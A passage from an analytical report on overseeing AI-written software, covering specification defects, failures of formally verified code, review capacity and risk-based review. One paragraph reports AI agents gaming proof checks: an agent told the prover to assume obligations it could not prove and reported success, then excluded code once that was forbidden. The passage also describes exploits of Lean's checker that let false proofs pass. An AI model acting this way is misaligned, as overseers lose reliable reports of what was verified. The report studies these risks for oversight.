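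These experiments used difficult material, and a postcondition for a short function may be easier to judge than a robot's possible plans. Still, a supervisor's approval of a formula seems to be weak evidence that the formula is right. Showing the supervisor examples could make that evidence stronger. If a specification accepts an empty list as the output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], a tool can show the user this case, and the user can decide whether it is acceptable without reading any logic. Feng and colleagues suggest showing users the input and output pairs that a specification accepts, and Siu and colleagues recommend showing example plans beside the rules. TiCoder's users judged examples of program behavior well, but none of these studies tested whether examples help people judge formulas.

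### Where verified software fails

People have found defects in verified software, mostly outside the proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and 11 in or around the "shim layer", the small amount of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

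More than eight months of searching turned up no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented the protocols that keep copies of data consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right. Four unverified systems in everyday use had 12 such bugs reported in one year. The unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have prevented such bugs in the code they covered.

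Agents have since written verified software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a programming language for high-integrity systems. The software includes encryption, secure connections and a messaging client, and its proofs comprise 49,280 obligations. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a data compression program that ten agents wrote and proved in Lean. A Claude agent that had the code but not the proofs ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately strange data. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two other bugs.

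| Software | Defect | Where it was | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet (2017) | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once | Specification | Removing the safeguard, after which the proof still passed |
| Agents' SSH program | Two fields swapped in the recipe for encryption keys | Specification, which did not cover the recipe | Connecting to another SSH program |
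| Agents' FrodoKEM encryption | Encoding correct for only the smallest setting | Specification, which did not cover the encoding | Official test values for larger settings |
| Verdi (2017) | A crash while saving could destroy the old copy of the data | Unverified code for the disk | Code review and tests |
| lean-zip | The archive reader trusted a false file size and ran out of memory | Unverified code | Random data |
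| lean-zip | Lean reserved too little memory for an enormous request | Software that runs the program | Random data |
| IronFleet (2017) | The build tool reported success after the prover had crashed | Verification tools | A separate fault that crashed the prover |

In Philipp's SSH program, the two sides still agreed to connect, because that step didn't depend on the swapped fields, but the first encrypted message came out as nonsense. The proofs were all correct, but for that program they established only that it would not crash or misuse memory. Nobody had formally stated how to derive the keys. The test that caught the error compared the program with one that other people had written from the same public standard, and most company software has no such counterpart to test against.

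Functional proofs also don't cover timing leaks like the one in the Django password check. Philipp had the agents run separate timing tools after each change and treat a leak as a failure.

The IronFleet experiment suggests a way to look for omissions in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted it. They then built a tool that disables parts of a program at random and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification doesn't require what the disabled code did. That code may meet a requirement nobody wrote down, or it may be an unwanted addition, and a person can decide which. The search is slow, needing about 8,000 attempts on average for one IronFleet function, though computing time is cheaper than it was in 2017. It can't find a missing rule that nobody implemented,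 because there is no code to disable.

A formal proof also depends on the proof checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results when extracting text from an extremely distant position. The logic gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole text. The security company used this mismatch to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. The proof needed an optional feature that accepts results from compiled code, and a Lean command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

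More serious faults were in the kernel, the small core that checks every Lean proof. Lean's July release notes (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. In September, Lean fixed three more kernel faults that AI systems had found in adversarial testing. Accidental errors are very unlikely to trigger such bugs, but an agent under pressure to produce a passing proof might exploit them. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some obligations told the prover to assume them, then reported success. When a rule forbade this, agents excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. A supervisor can have a program list all assumptions and exclusions, but a person still has to review the list because some exclusions are legitimate.

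### Properties that are easy to state

The main argument against proofs used to be the amount of work they took, which has fallen sharply. Philipp supervised three of the projects for about 16 hours in total, with 150 euros in fees for the AI models, and wrote no code or proofs. One of them, the FrodoKEM encryption, took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. From this single comparison, Philipp estimates an overall saving of 20 to 40 times.

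For most of that software, the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside the memory set aside for the data or using a value before setting it. This property is narrow, but it is useful for oversight because it means the same thing in every program. Experts can define it once, and nobody has to work out what a particular customer wants. Attackers have exploited such memory errors for decades, and 105 million attempts to find one in lean-zip's verified code failed.

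Other properties are nearly as easy to state. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. Anyone can understand that and agree that it should be true. This theorem isn't enough on its own, because two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it, so lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

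The specification can even replace the code when many programs need the same kind of component. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the published description of a network format into a small specialised language. A verified tool then generates the program that reads the format. Researchers have used 3DGen for 20 standard formats. The translation can still be wrong, but many organisations use the same formats, so they can share the work of checking it.

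An organisation can also find properties of its own that apply to many features. For the invoice company, one is

invoice ∈ result ⇒ the invoice belongs to the signed-in customer.

Proving this for the only function that can fetch invoices would cover every page that agents later build on it. An empty result satisfies the one-way implication, which is correct here because an empty result reveals nobody's data. The company still needs an ordinary test that customers receive their invoices.

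## What happens to oversight as the volume of AI-written software grows?

A company can prove once that a function shared by many features follows a rule. But most requirements concern a single feature, so each new feature brings its own omissions, ambiguities and wrong rules. If agents let a company build ten times as many features, its staff will have less time to check each one.

### A model of missed defects

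Suppose that a company builds N features and that each feature's specification contains d defects. Every feature goes through k checks that start from the specification, such as an inspection, an AI review or a set of generated tests. A share b of the defects is invisible to all of these checks, because nothing in the specification points to them and none of the checkers knows the missing fact. Each check finds a share p of the rest, independently of the others. Together the checks then miss a share of

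b + (1 − b)(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>,

and the number of missed defects is this share times N × d.

The numbers in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured b. They assume five defects per feature, a b of 20% and a p of 60%. That p is higher than the share of defects that lone readers found in the NASA inspection experiments.

| Checks per feature | Share missed (%) | Missed in 100 features | Missed in 1,000 features |
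|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 260 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 33 | 164 | 1,640 |
| 3 | 25 | 126 | 1,256 |
| 6 | 20.3 | 102 | 1,016 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

Going from three checks to six removes only 24 more defects per 100 features, while keeping three checks and halving b to 10% would remove 47 more. Reducing b matters even more as the volume of software grows. A company that wants to miss no more defects in 1,000 features than it used to miss in 100 must cut the share it misses from 25% to 2.5%, which no number of these checks can achieve while b is 20%.

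The assumption that checks are independent is optimistic. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that one review session found 57% of the defects in five of its own project's artifacts, while a panel of three reviewers with different personas found 84%. Three independent sessions would have found about 92%, so the panel missed twice as many defects as independence predicts. A b (the share of defects that every session misses) of about 12% would explain the difference. That estimate is a rough fit to five artifacts and excludes defects that nobody found, so the true b could be much larger.

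The size of b also depends on who does the checking. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares people's and AI reviewers' comments on changes to agents' instruction files, which resemble specifications. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of the human comments and 5.4% of the AI ones. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the full repository. Of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised, the best AI reviewer raised 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. These figures don't mean that AI reviewers miss 96% of defects, because the scoring was strict and gave no credit for different but equally valid concerns. The results suggest that adding AI reviewers increases k without lowering b by much.

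### Less time per feature

The model applies the same checks to every feature, however many there are. Machines can keep that up, but a person who has to read ten times as many features has a tenth of the time for each.

Suppose that a reviewer misses 40% of the visible defects in two hours, and would miss 40% of the remainder in another two. By the same rule, a reviewer with 12 minutes misses 0.4<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 91%, of the visible defects. If this review is the only check, the total number of missed defects rises nearly 18-fold, from 260 in 100 features to about 4,650 in 1,000. The rule probably overestimates the effect of shorter reviews, because readers find the easy defects early, and extra time made little difference to the students who read the costume shop specification.

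At some companies, developers already submit more code than reviewers can keep up with. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical change a Meta developer submitted contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. Combined, these increases mean about three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth to agents. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

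Human review of agent-written code has become more common in public projects, but the reviewer is often the developer who invoked the agent. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests (proposed code changes). Among accepted agent-written pull requests, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For specification defects, it seems right not to count that developer, because someone who left a requirement out of the prompt will probably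 also overlook it when reading the code.

More code hasn't meant visibly worse code so far, either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and finds that their pull requests in popular projects contained signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's did, and needed no more follow-up work per line. Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of the others, and reviewers took longer to start on them. These measures describe the code, so they wouldn't show whether it missed a requirement that nobody wrote down.

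### Defects between features

Two specifications can each be right and still conflict. Suppose one feature lets a customer download past invoices and another lets the customer add colleagues to the account. Even if both features meet their specifications, a new colleague can then read ten years of invoices, including some the customer considers private.

A system with N features has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500, about a hundred times as many. If one pair in 1,000 conflicts, the smaller system has about five conflicts and the larger one about 500. Most features in a well-organised system never affect each other, so conflicts should grow more slowly than this, but their number can still grow faster than the number of features. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found a related pattern in public projects, where reviewers'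 comments pointed to code outside the change more often in larger repositories. This was true of both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Comparing a feature only with its own specification doesn't check that code.

### Defects that matter more than others

A count of missed defects gives equal weight to a wrongly sorted list and a leak of customers' invoices. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Many are routine, but a small fraction cause severe incidents through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or wrong settings. If a company misses 1,256 defects and only 1% are serious, it has missed about 13 serious ones. It could cope with far more growth than the total suggests if its checks find serious defects at least as often as trivial ones. The security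 benchmarks give little reason to assume they do, because agents did worst where protection depended on a rule that only the owner knew.

Defects also repeat, so finding one can help fix many. If a hundred features lack the same access rule and somebody notices the gap in one, the company can add a standing requirement and have agents repair the others the same day. Adding similar features is therefore less dangerous than adding new kinds of features, as long as somebody writes a standing requirement for each defect found.

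### Can specification review replace code review?

People would have less to read if they reviewed specifications instead of code. Lahiri argues that once developers accept code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it does what the user meant. A well-chosen class invariant, a statement that must stay true of a whole module, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

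Machines can check more code against specifications as the volume grows, but deciding whether a specification is right doesn't scale in the same way because, by Lahiri's own account, only the user can do it. Generated specifications also catch only some bugs. In research that Lahiri cites, AI-written postconditions for large Java projects caught one in eight real bugs, including some that an older tool had missed.

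Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, want specifications to become the main thing that people review, and perhaps the official record from which agents rebuild the code. Their system, developed at Meta, writes the specification after a coding session, using the conversation and the finished code. A fresh agent that has seen neither must then rebuild the change from the specification alone. The result gets a score from 0 to 6,

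3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of expected behaviours present) + (1 if the whole fits the original intent).

The average for real changes at the company was 5.06, compared with 4.23 when the agent worked from the developers' own descriptions of their changes. Rewriting the weaker specifications up to three times and keeping the best version of each raised the average to 5.74. The code changes were 5.6 times as long as the specifications, so a reviewer might cover over five times as much software in the same hours by reading them instead of the code. If the volume of software grew tenfold, reviewers would still have nearly twice as much to read as before.

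Paltenghi and Chandra's proposal depends on people finding defects in these specifications, which they have not yet tested. Rebuilding the code doesn't test for omissions. If nobody in the session mentioned that customers may see only their own invoices, the rule will probably be missing from the code, the specification and the list of expected behaviours, and the rebuilt program can still score 6 out of 6. Comparing several rebuilt programs may not help. When two agents worked from the same specification and both failed, their code was nearly as similar as when both succeeded (0.86 against 0.89, where 1 means identical text). A weak specification had often led them to the same wrong solution.

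Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that specifications save any work. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code or something very like it. The main example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI invites people to rebuild from its published specification. That specification is a sixth the size of the code. It lists database fields, gives formulas for the delay between retries and sets out whole algorithms in near-code. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after repairs it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

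AfterVibe's specifications were also about a sixth of the size of the code, and agents mostly succeeded with them. Those agents were changing existing projects, where they could look up names and conventions, whereas Gonzalez's agent started without any code. One failed attempt in early 2026 is also weak evidence about the agents available now. But AfterVibe's results partly support Gonzalez. Specifications of about 2,100 characters scored 4.81, while those of about 11,800 characters scored 5.55. The longer ones repeated 62.6% of the code's distinctive names and values word for word.

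The argument is strongest for a specification that has to reproduce one particular program. A supervisor often needs only a much less detailed one. "A customer can read only invoices issued to that customer" isn't code, and many programs satisfy it. The agent then makes every decision that the sentence leaves open, and a person who no longer reads code won't see those decisions.

Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, is concerned with the cost of correcting mistakes. Berry collects studies from 1981 onwards and concludes that correcting a requirements error during coding typically costs ten times what writing the right code at the start would have cost. If programmers write a first version at a cost of C and later have to change 10% of it, they spend

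C + 10 × 0.1C = 2C.

Berry hypothesizes that correcting AI-written code takes people significantly more work than correcting their own, because they first have to study code they have never seen. Berry admits that the evidence is anecdotal. In one study by the company Uplevel, about 800 developers who had started using GitHub Copilot were no more productive than a year earlier and produced 41% more defects. A proper experiment is hard to arrange, because a program small enough for volunteers doesn't resemble industrial software, and no company wants to build a large system twice.

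The factor of ten comes from projects in which people wrote and repaired the code, and Berry's own table gives a factor of about five for the Bosch voltage converter. Agents now do many of the repairs, and in the experiment with late constraints they rewrote only about nine lines on average. The old factor is therefore probably too high for a correction that somebody has already requested. Agents help less with noticing the mistake, and they can't take back invoices that strangers have read. Berry makes a good case for settling requirements early, but that doesn't justify dropping code review. Without it, when an agent's repair fails, someone who has never read the code has to learn it under pressure.

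Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, proposes letting agents review nearly everything and reserving human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which somebody is legally accountable. Monperrus points out that human review was never very good at finding deep logical errors, and that people tend to approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass. That weakens the case for making people read every line. The proposed safeguard is agreement among several AI reviewers, but this adds the kind of checks that don't change b. Projects also seem to trust AI reviews less than human ones. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects accepted 45.2% of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. People may have chosen to review the more promising pull requests, so the gap doesn't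 measure review quality.

The best amount of specification probably depends on the work. An article published by O'Reilly argues that total cost, including later corrections, is lowest somewhere between no specification and a complete one. Routine data processing benefits from more detail because tests can check it, while exploratory work mainly needs boundaries. The article also recommends that a team review the specification before agents build from it, and remove design details once the code exists so that agents don't follow outdated text.

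### How some teams divide the work

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners whom they had found through a survey of 50 computer science alumni in Switzerland. One of them estimated that reviewing an agent's work takes three to four times as long as generating it. These teams had not replaced code review with specifications. They spread supervision over three layers:

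- *Preventive guardrails* guide the agent before it writes code. They include specifications, architectural plans and files of standing instructions.
- *Executable guardrails* run automatically on the result. They include tests and linters, which are programs that search code for violations of fixed rules.
- *Human oversight* covers what the team can't write down as a rule, mainly whether the design makes sense and whether people can maintain it.

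The same practitioner spent two thirds of the time refining specifications. Another insisted that every important rule must be in a linter, so that human reviewers can focus on questions of judgement. People also read more closely when the stakes were higher. A short-lived prototype might need no reading at all, but somebody had to understand every statement in a database migration.

One team let AI-written changes accumulate for several months without enough people to review them. It noticed the architectural problems so late that it had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. The manager who described this thought that a team writing by hand would have produced less code and might have noticed the problems earlier.

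In terms of the model, the preventive layer reduces d and the executable layer adds checks. Only the human layer can lower b, and the interviewees used it mostly to check architecture, where a missing billing rule doesn't show up. The study is small and relies on self-reports. One interviewee is also a co-author, although he joined after the other researcher had settled the themes. In the wider survey, only 13 of 50 respondents used files of standing instructions, and six used a workflow that goes from requirements to design to tasks, so full layered supervision was probably still uncommon.

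### Do better specifications go with fewer bugs?

The comparison of public projects by Claudino and colleagues provides some evidence on this. They scored each project from 0 to 3 on ten qualities of its specifications and plans, for a total of up to 30, and compared projects that scored 23 or more with those that scored 18 or less. They left out a few projects that the tools couldn't analyse. The table shows medians.

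| Measure | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes as a share of recorded changes (%) | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

The difference in bug fixes between the two groups is large. The difference in bug density is tiny and could be due to chance, although density fell slightly as scores rose across all the projects. Vulnerabilities differed clearly between the two groups but showed no significant trend across all the projects.

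The comparison is observational, so something other than better specifications may have reduced the bug fixes. For example, larger teams may write better specifications because they have more people to coordinate. The researchers also identified bug fixes by a label such as "fix" at the start of the description, so the results depend on each project's labelling habits. The bug counts came from a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. It cannot detect a missing requirement, so these counts would barely change even if better specifications prevented every omission.

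More thorough specifications take longer to read, too. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that nobody would want to read everything that agents produce.

### Checks that do not start from the specification

A company can lower b only by adding information that the specification lacks. Some other measures don't change b but reduce the harm from undetected defects.

| Measure | Failures it addresses | Evidence | Human time |
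|---|---|---|---|
| Running prototype | Omissions, ambiguities and incorrect statements that users can see | Long-standing advice, no measured detection rate | Perhaps an hour of future users' time per feature |
| Code review chosen by risk | Unwanted additions, missing security rules, false assumptions visible in the code | Good for predicting outages, thin for other failures | Careful reading of a small share of changes |
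| Production monitoring | False domain assumptions, slow performance, some outdated statements | Case histories and common practice | Choosing alarms, then following them up |
| Limits on permissions | Unwanted additions | Experiments with stated limits | Mostly once per project, plus exceptions |
| Staged release | Failures that early users meet and report | Common practice, effect not measured separately | Little per release |
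| Outside testers | Omissions, ambiguities, incorrect and outdated statements | Indirect | Hours per feature |

A bookkeeper who tries a prototype of the invoice page will notice that last week's unpaid invoice is missing, whatever the agent took "past" to mean. But she won't notice that strangers could read her invoices, or that the page will fail when thousands of people use it at once. Trying prototypes takes time from people outside the development team who have other jobs, so it makes sense to show them several features in one sitting.

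Meta has published a detailed account of how it uses risk to decide which code changes need human review. Its system, RADAR, approves a change without a human reviewer if the change comes from an eligible source, gets a low risk score from a model that predicts production incidents, and passes an AI review and automatic tests. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

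If serious specification defects were equally concentrated, a reviewer with 200 hours for 1,000 features would do best to spend two hours on each of the riskiest 100. At a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer would find 36% of the serious defects that a reader can see. Under the harsh rule used earlier, a reviewer who spent 12 minutes on every feature would find about 9%.

RADAR had approved and merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues reported on it. These changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes that are likely to be safe, so these rates don't show that AI review is as good as human review. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar project at Prime Video, whose designers want the system to flag risky changes for engineers rather than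 block releases on its own.

A score that predicts incidents can also miss failures that cause no immediate incident. An outdated retention period may cause no outage for years, so the change behind it could be scored as harmless. The invoice company would have to add its own triggers for human review, such as any change that affects who can see an invoice. The reviewer also needs to know the company's rules, because comparing the code only with the specification repeats a kind of check that already exists.

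Monitoring can reveal that the world no longer matches the specification, but only after a failure and only if somebody chose to measure the right thing. Spacecraft engineers have long discovered requirements this way. Investigating alarms takes longer than setting them up, and false alarms increase with the number of features unless somebody keeps removing them.

Limits on permissions work even against actions that nobody thought of. Stated limits were enough in the study by Qu and colleagues, but technical limits are safer. A single password that opens only the staging environment protects the live database during every task that uses that password, whether there are ten tasks or 10,000. People spend their time mainly on exceptions, and a team that grants every exception soon has no limits left. Permissions don't stop an agent from leaving a rule out of code it is allowed to write.

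In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version before everyone else. Suppose the invoice company has 100,000 customers and starts with 1% of them. If a defect affects one customer in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 will encounter it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is about 10%. Someone then has to report the defect, and a customer who can suddenly read a competitor's invoices may not. A small first group also puts little load on the server, so it won't reveal that downloads break off under the heavier load of the first working day of the month. Meta releases changes in stages, watches the logs and goes back to the old version if something breaks, but Adams and colleagues don't separate the effect of staged release from that of the other safeguards.

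Testing by outsiders who have never seen the specification addresses b most directly. A bookkeeper from another firm, asked to do a month's accounts with the software, brings expectations that the specification didn't shape. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, every Munich student who had the flawed specification overlooked the subtle error. No study has measured how many specification defects such testers find.

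They also take the most time, perhaps four hours per feature, so a company with 1,000 features can't test them all this way. It can test a random sample instead. Suppose testers examine 25 features that have already passed every other check, and find 20 defects. That is 0.8 per feature, which suggests about 800 defects in the whole system, plus those the testers missed. The estimate is rough, but it takes only about 100 hours of testing, and a sample of 25 gives nearly the same precision for 10,000 features as for 1,000.
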